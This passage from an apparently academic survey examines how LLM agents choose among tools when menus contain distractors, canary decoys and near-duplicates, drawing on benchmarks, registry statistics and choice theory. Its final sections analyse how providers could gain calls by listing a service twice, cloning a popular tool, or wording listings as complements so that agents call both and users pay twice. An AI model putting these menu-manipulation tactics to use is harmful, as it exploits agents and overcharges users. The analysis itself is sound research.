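Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, found that more distractors lowered success for some models. They wrote 47 tasks for a set of 315 tools, many of them in simulated applications such as a shop and a messaging service, and tested four models with anywhere from no distractors to the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once more than 300 tools were available, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance.

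| | DynamicMCPBench | ComplexMCP |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Kind of distractor | Number of distractors |
| Distractors | Eight, up to all look-alikes | None up to the full set, irrelevant to the task |
| Tasks | 350 | 47 |
| Length | Chains of 5 dependent calls on average in the full collection | About 10 valid calls per task for the strongest model |
| Effect of a stray call | Usually none, if the agent still gets the required results | Task fails if the call makes an unwanted change |
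| Result | Accuracy flat for five models | Success falls clearly for two of four models |

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one study changed the kind of distractor and the other changed the number. Kamiński and colleagues also saw a decline when they lengthened the tool list. MiniMax-M3 solved 44% of 150 tasks with the short list and 36% with all 1,168 tools. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the decline is uncertain, but it is in the same direction as in ComplexMCP. The routing model Jev's odds also shifted more as its list of options grew.

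Task length probably matters too. Suppose an agent picks the right tool with probability 0.99 at each step, and one wrong pick ruins the task. Lowering the log-odds of the right pick by one nat at every step cuts success from 95% to 87% on a five-call task, from 90% to 76% on a ten-call task, and from 55% to 20% on a 60-call task. ComplexMCP's hardest tasks need more than 60 calls. Choi and colleagues likewise found that similar distractors did the most harm on many-step problems.

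The models also differ in age. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are the oldest of the four in the ComplexMCP test, while GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro date from 2026.

A fall in success also doesn't show that the models chose distractors. GPT-4o averaged only 3.9 valid calls per task with the full menu, compared with 10.1 for human testers, so it may often have stopped too early. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that long menus dilute a model's attention, but they compared success and completion across menu lengths, not calls to distractors. With 47 tasks, each task changes the success rate by about two percentage points.

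### Canary tools and semantic decoys

In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) directly counted calls to wrong tools. They made flawed versions of 12 real tools, called canaries, each with one particular defect. Eight models attempted 120 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 8,640 runs: with no canaries, with the canary types assigned to that task, and with all six types.

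A semantic decoy has the same parameters as the original tool and a reworded name and description, but it is described as returning cached data. This makes it close to a dominated tool. In one run that required the latest dollar-yen exchange rate, GPT-4.1 called the decoy `find_online` instead of `web_search`.

The table shows how often models called each type at least once in tasks assigned that type. The hosted models are two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

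| Canary | Defect | Six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic decoy | Returns cached data | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Capability mirage | Boasts of power the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login it doesn't mention | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Granularity trap | Works only for one special case | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
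| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key the agent lacks | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

Hosted models therefore rarely called semantic decoys. They may have avoided them only because they recognised the stock phrase about cached data, so Anand and Chattaraj softened the wording of three types of canary, including semantic decoys. For the three strongest models, the average share of calls that went to canaries of any type barely changed, from 7.9% to 7.5%.

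The decoy results can't show an attraction effect, because testing for one would require a second good tool for the same job. They also make changes in odds hard to measure. If a decoy's share doubled from 2.1%, its log-odds would rise by 0.7 nats, but accuracy would fall by only two points.

The comparison between the two canary conditions is more informative for random utility. These are the numbers of runs, out of 360 per condition, in which each hosted model called at least one canary:

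| Model | Assigned types only | All six types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 110 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 5 |

Adding more wrong tools reduced the total from 376 runs to 276. For a single choice, this would violate regularity, because the canaries' combined share can fall only if a real tool, or making no call, gains share. GPT-5.2's drop is about 3.6 standard errors if its runs are independent. Its success rate stayed about the same, so it hadn't given up more often.

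This suggests a regularity violation but doesn't demonstrate one. The counts cover whole runs with several calls each, and a model that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to call a canary. The runs also reuse the same 120 tasks. Counting only the first call in each run would remove the first problem. If the pattern survived, the added tools must have changed how the model judged the existing ones. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that capable models read descriptions more carefully when more canaries are present. Alternatively, the original may stand out among its altered versions, much as the tool with the rarer description did for Gemini in the email experiment.

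Of the two small models, Qwen3-8B called a canary in 144 runs with the assigned types and in 293 with all six, as it began calling canaries repeatedly. Llama's count fell from 162 to 62, but only because it nearly stopped calling tools.

### Near-duplicates in a large registry

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) also includes near-duplicates but does not report results for them separately. Its 100 tools include pairs such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, along with risky, premature and unrelated tools. Across 102 tasks and four models, agents that saw all 100 tools succeeded 83% of the time and made 1.25 wrong calls per task. A filter that showed only the next tool needed raised success to 99%. This supports filtering but does not show how agents choose between near-duplicates, because the filtered agents saw only one tool at a time.

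The follow-up, *ToolMenuBench* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026), does have a separate near-duplicate condition. Its published success rate for that condition, 90.6%, again comes from the filter. Many of the near-duplicates are really distractors, because they differ in what they require or do.

### Looking at the right tool and picking another

*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents choose the wrong tool because they overlook the right one in a crowded menu. It measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its prompt. Three small open models each handled 300 requests with about five tools on the menu, and they picked the wrong tool in 198 of the 900 trials. In 80% of these failures, the right tool's entry received more attention than any other tool's.

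Chen then tried several repairs, all of which require knowing the right answer in advance.

| Change | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| Right tool listed first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| Right tool listed twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| More attention to the right tool's entry | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Higher output score for the right name | 59.1% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

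Reordering or duplicating the tool repaired at most 23% of failures. The net gain was close to zero because the changes also turned right answers into wrong ones. Listing the right tool first fixed about 36 trials and broke about 36 others.

The model often didn't choose the tool it attended to most, so attention evidently doesn't measure preference, and an experimenter can't infer choice shares from it. Making a tool more prominent in the prompt also may not get it chosen. Attention still influences the choice, because boosting it changed the outcome in most failures. Part of that effect may have come from the model copying the tool's name, which is inside the boosted text. When Chen left the name out of the boost, it corrected 43.9% of failures but turned 38.7% of successes into failures.

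The duplication result also bears on regularity. The test picks the highest-scoring name, so each request has one fixed winner. When the right tool was duplicated, a rival won about 29 trials that the right tool had won before. If the second entry counts as an added option, the rival's share rose from zero to one in each of those trials. But the extra entry may also have changed the positions of the other entries, and reordering alone turned just as many successes into failures, so position could explain these cases.

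The failures partly reflect the scoring method, since the models named the right tool 92.9% of the time when they wrote their calls freely. The prompts were also far shorter than ComplexMCP's 30,000 tokens of tool descriptions, so the results don't rule out that models overlook tools in very long lists.

### What the benchmarks would need to publish

To turn a benchmark into an IIA test, its developers would have to publish the exact menu of tools the model saw before its first call, in order, and which tool it called first, if any. The test needs the first call because later calls also depend on earlier results. In DynamicMCPBench, for example, an equally good tool can return an error if the recorded run never used it, which makes the agent more likely to switch to another tool.

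The developers would also need to repeat runs on menus that differ by one tool and, to avoid separation, use requests that at least two tools can handle. Several benchmarks already have some of these features.

| Benchmark | Already useful | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMATH | Nested menus with 5 to 50 distractors, at five levels of similarity | Problems that models can't solve without tools; repeated first choices |
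| Canary tools | The same tasks with and without extra canaries; released logs | First calls counted by menu; two good tools per task |
| ToolChoiceConfusion | Visible and chosen tools logged at each step | Repeated random draws; menus that differ by one tool |
| DynamicMCPBench | Lists of interchangeable tools; a verdict for every run | The menu and first call behind each verdict |
| ComplexMCP | The same tasks with growing menus | Calls to each distractor; more tasks |

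DynamicMCPBench's lists of interchangeable tools are especially promising for testing independence of irrelevant alternatives. Of its 4,651 required tool calls, 721 can be met by any of two or more tools, so an agent can choose between them without making an error. Recording which of two such tools the agent calls, with and without a third available, would show whether the third changes the odds between them.

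Chen's experiment might need the least extra work. It already scores every tool name on every request, so publishing the scores from before and after duplication would show, without repeated sampling, how the odds changed. Giving the copy its own name and putting it at the end of the menu would make the experiment a direct clone test on tools.

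## Duplicate tools in registries, shortlists and usage records

Public tool registries contain many near-duplicates. Li and colleagues took the tool variants for their selection experiment from the metadata of 367,174 tools in five MCP server registries. They used a language model to find the tools that do each of five jobs, then removed repeated records and those without a description or parameters. This left 639 tools for getting the weather, 288 for sending an email, 247 for opening a GitHub issue, 109 for placing an order and 83 for creating a pull request.

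Of the 288 email tools, 169 are named `send_email`, ignoring capitals and punctuation. About two thirds of those have only a brief description, but their parameters differ much more. The most common of their 78 parameter sets (`to`, `subject`, `body`, `cc` and `bcc`) appears in 25 records, while the 71 rarest together cover 91. The largest group of near-duplicate `send_email` tools therefore has 25 members if near-duplicates must share both a name and a set of parameters, but it could have well over a hundred if small differences in parameters don't matter.

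These counts cover the tools developers publish. An agent sees several of these tools together only if its user connects several such servers or its host searches a registry.

### Copied code

For *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,508 repositories of MCP servers and 1,353 of Skills, which are packages of written instructions for agents, to look for copied code. They scored the similarity, from 0 to 100, of pairs of repositories by different developers in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the percentage of all the distinct words and symbols in two repositories that appear in both. The program ssdeep compares fuzzy fingerprints of the code and gives high scores when long stretches match.

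Two repositories can also score highly because they use the same framework, so the researchers checked 20 pairs by hand in each score range. The results for MCP servers were:

| Score | Pairs by Jaccard | Clones in sample | Pairs by ssdeep | Clones in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 758 | 12 of 20 | 517 | 17 of 20 |
| 60–80 | 9,054 | 6 of 20 | 2,194 | 9 of 20 |
| 40–60 | 107,481 | 5 of 20 | 4,403 | 3 of 20 |
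| 20–40 | 1,033,069 | 0 of 20 | 1,584 | 1 of 20 |

The 758 pairs with the highest Jaccard scores involve 441 repositories, about 6% of the MCP repositories. The largest group linked by such pairs has 38 repositories. Kim and colleagues call cloning "pervasive", which seems too strong for 6%, especially since only 60% of the sampled pairs were clones.

But most clones may have lower scores, and the total is very uncertain. If a quarter of the pairs in the 40–60 Jaccard range are clones, as in the sample, that range alone contains about 27,000 clone pairs. The sample had only 20 pairs, so the true number could be between 12,000 and 50,000. The ssdeep samples imply only about 2,200 clone pairs with scores above 20, although ssdeep can miss copies that developers have edited heavily.

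Cloned code also doesn't always produce near-duplicate tools on a menu, because a developer who copies a server can rewrite its descriptions. Tools with unrelated code can easily end up with the same description by accident, since half of the MCP tool descriptions are 10 tokens or shorter.

Kim and colleagues excluded pairs by the same developer from their main counts, so those counts don't show how often providers list their own service twice.

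### When copies fill the shortlist

A host with hundreds of tools often uses a retriever, a program that ranks the tools by how well they match the request and gives the model only the closest few. Near-duplicates have similar text, so they rank close together and can push a different tool off the list.

This can make the whole system violate IIA even if the model follows Luce's rule exactly. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the retriever passes three tools to the model. For one request, it ranks B first, C second and A third. Then somebody adds B′, a copy of B that ranks just below it.

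| | Rank before | Share before | Rank after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.500 | 4 | 0 (not shown) |
| B | 1 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.375 |
| B′ | – | – | 2 | 0.375 |
| C | 2 | 0.200 | 3 | 0.250 |

The model picks B 1.5 times as often as C both before and after the registry gains a copy of B, as Luce's rule requires. But the odds of A against B fall from 5:3 to zero, which violates the rule. Regularity fails too, since B and C both gain share.

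The change is smaller but more misleading when the retriever's ranking varies between requests. Suppose B′ pushes A off the list on one request in five and doesn't make the list on the others. The average shares are then 0.400 for A, 0.315 for B, 0.075 for B′ and 0.210 for C. B′ gets few calls, B, which it resembles, gains share, and A loses a fifth of its calls. This looks like a strong attraction effect, although B′ never made B more attractive to the model.

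To test the model, an experimenter therefore has to record the list the retriever returns. The behaviour of the whole system matters more to users and providers.

A retriever could prevent this crowding by merging near-duplicates before it fills the list, but merging tools with similar text could remove the only version with a field the request needs, such as `cc` in an email tool.

### How many tools to pass on

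A longer shortlist has room for tools that duplicates would push off a shorter one, but it gives the model more wrong tools to choose from. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* measured both effects with a pool of 370 functions. A word-matching program ranked the functions for each of 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one from the list it received. The researchers compared fixed lists of one and five tools with an adaptive list, whose length a small trained program chose for each request.

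| | One tool | Adaptive list | Five tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Right tool on the list | 65.0% | 76.9% | 84.2% |
| Claude picks it when it is listed | 100% | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Right overall | 65.0% | 71.7% | 73.3% |

Claude picked the right tool at a higher rate from the adaptive list than from the five-tool list, but each rate counts only the requests for which the list included the right tool. The difference was largest on the 23 requests for which the right tool ranked second to fifth. The five-tool list included it every time, and Claude picked it on 14 requests (60.9%). The adaptive list included it on only about 14, and Claude picked it on about 11. The five-tool list therefore produced more right answers despite its lower rate. Over all 120 requests, the two lists did almost equally well, with 88 right answers from the five-tool list and 86 from the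 adaptive list.

Near-duplicates may also have lowered the measured accuracy. The pool includes both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, but the benchmark accepts only one function per request, so some of Claude's errors may have been harmless.

The researchers' results on another benchmark, ToolBench, can be used to estimate how much harm copies could do. The right tool ranked first on 272 of 600 requests and second to fifth on 116, so a five-tool list included it 64.7% of the time. If the top-ranked tool on every request gained four copies that ranked just below it, the list would contain five versions of one tool. It would then include the right tool only on the 45.3% of requests where that tool ranked first.

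An adaptive list would recover only part of this loss. On the 76 ToolBench requests where the right tool ranked 6th to 20th, the adaptive list included it 16.7% of the time, while a five-tool list never did.

### Menus that depend on the request

Usage records come from real work and contain far more tool calls than any experiment. They show which tools agents call and how often, but they are much weaker evidence of how an added tool changes an agent's choices, because hosts don't assign menus at random. A retriever lists a tool when the request seems to suit it, so different menus go with different requests.

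*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) shows how choice data can suggest a decoy effect where there is none. In its example, a food-delivery platform has a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria, and half the customers prefer each. An expensive new sushi restaurant joins, and nobody ever orders from it. The platform shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. The original sushi restaurant then gets 10% of orders when the new one is not on the menu and 90% when it is. Every customer still ordered from their favourite restaurant, and the shares differ only because the platform showed the new one mostly to sushi lovers.

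Wang proves that the same kind of explanation can account for any choice records. For each menu and each option chosen from it, one can assume that some customers like that option best and saw only that menu. An analyst who doesn't know how the platform assigned the menus therefore can't use the records to refute random utility, even if they seem to violate regularity.

The records can still put bounds on what would have happened if everyone had seen the same menu. In the example, half the customers saw each menu. Of all customers, 45% chose the original sushi restaurant from the longer menu and 5% chose it from the shorter one. All of them prefer it to the pizzeria, so 50% would choose it if everyone saw the shorter menu. If everyone saw the longer menu, between 45% and 50% would choose it, because some of the 5% might prefer the new restaurant. Adding the new restaurant therefore can't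 have raised the original's share.

To apply this method to tools, an analyst needs to know how often each menu appeared and what the agent chose from it. The method also assumes that each chooser has a fixed ranking that doesn't depend on the menu, so it can't test whether language models have one, which is the question here.

A host can get better evidence by removing a tool from the menu on a random 1% of requests. With 100,000 suitable requests a month, this would give 1,000 trials without the tool to compare with the other 99,000, which would be a fair test of regularity. But as with any pooled shares, choices that follow Luce's rule could still look like substitution.

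### Calls that follow earlier calls

*Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* introduces TBMT, a benchmark for how an agent's earlier tool calls affect its later ones. The paper finds that models tend to reuse tools they have already called, even after other exchanges with the user, and that this reuse can lead them to call the wrong tool.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) measured how long such habits last. Agents handled scheduling tasks over 90 turns with three groups of five interchangeable tools. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and the reliable group could change without warning. Ye counted how often an agent used the same combination of groups throughout a 25-turn period, ignoring turns on which it called none of them. MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each did so in 66% of periods, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 50% and GPT-5.5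 in 9%.

DeepSeek often settled on one group early in a run and stayed with it, whether or not that group was the reliable one. GPT-5.5 varied its calls more, partly because it often tried several groups in one turn. When the reliable group was one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 made only about a quarter of its calls to that group but still completed 87% of turns.

Such habits make usage records less informative than their size suggests. If an agent makes 25 calls per session and always repeats its first choice, then 1,000 sessions contain 1,000 choices, not 25,000. An analyst who treated every call as independent would report standard errors five times too small. Using only the first call in each session avoids this. It also avoids underestimating the appeal of a copy added during ongoing sessions, when many agents have already settled on an older tool.

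Some of the repetition comes from the tasks themselves, since an agent usually has to search for a file before opening it. *AutoTool* (2025) uses these regular sequences to select the next tool without running the language model. Records from an agent that works this way would include tool calls that the language model did not choose.

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it chose a tool out of habit or preference. *BiasBusters* reports, from a preliminary look, that this reasoning often includes no explanation for picking one tool over its equivalents.

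### What a provider gains from a second listing

If B's provider lists the service twice, how much the provider gains depends on both the model and the retriever. The table gives the combined share of the two listings in the three-tool example. The last column assumes that the copy pushes A off a three-tool shortlist.

| How the model treats the copy | One listing | Two listings, A still shown | Two listings, A pushed off |
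|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitution | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Luce's rule | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Under full substitution, a provider gains nothing from a second listing if all the tools are shown. But if the list is short enough, the second listing can double the provider's share by displacing a competitor from the list. A model that treats copies sensibly therefore doesn't remove the incentive to publish them.

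Further copies bring smaller gains. Under Luce's rule with every tool shown, a third listing raises the combined share to 0.56 and a fourth to 0.63. If the providers of A and C also list their tools twice, all three tools return to their original shares, and the menu is twice as long. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* estimates about 200 tokens per tool, so the three extra listings would add about 600 tokens to every request.

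A second listing can also make a tool less likely to be chosen. The email results of Li and colleagues imply that, for Gemini, adding a copy of the tool with the fuller description would cut the combined share from 0.83 to about 0.24.

If an agent can call several tools at once, the wording of the two listings also matters. In another of Ye's experiments, GPT-5.5 called all five groups of cloud-storage tools on every turn when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but an average of 1.15 groups when the descriptions presented them as rival providers. A provider paid per call might therefore earn more by presenting a second listing as a complement to the first, and the user would pay twice if both did the same job.

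Other developers have an even clearer incentive to copy a popular tool. When all the tools are shown, a developer who clones B gets 15% of calls under full substitution, all taken from B. Under Luce's rule, the developer gets 23%, taken from B and the other two tools.
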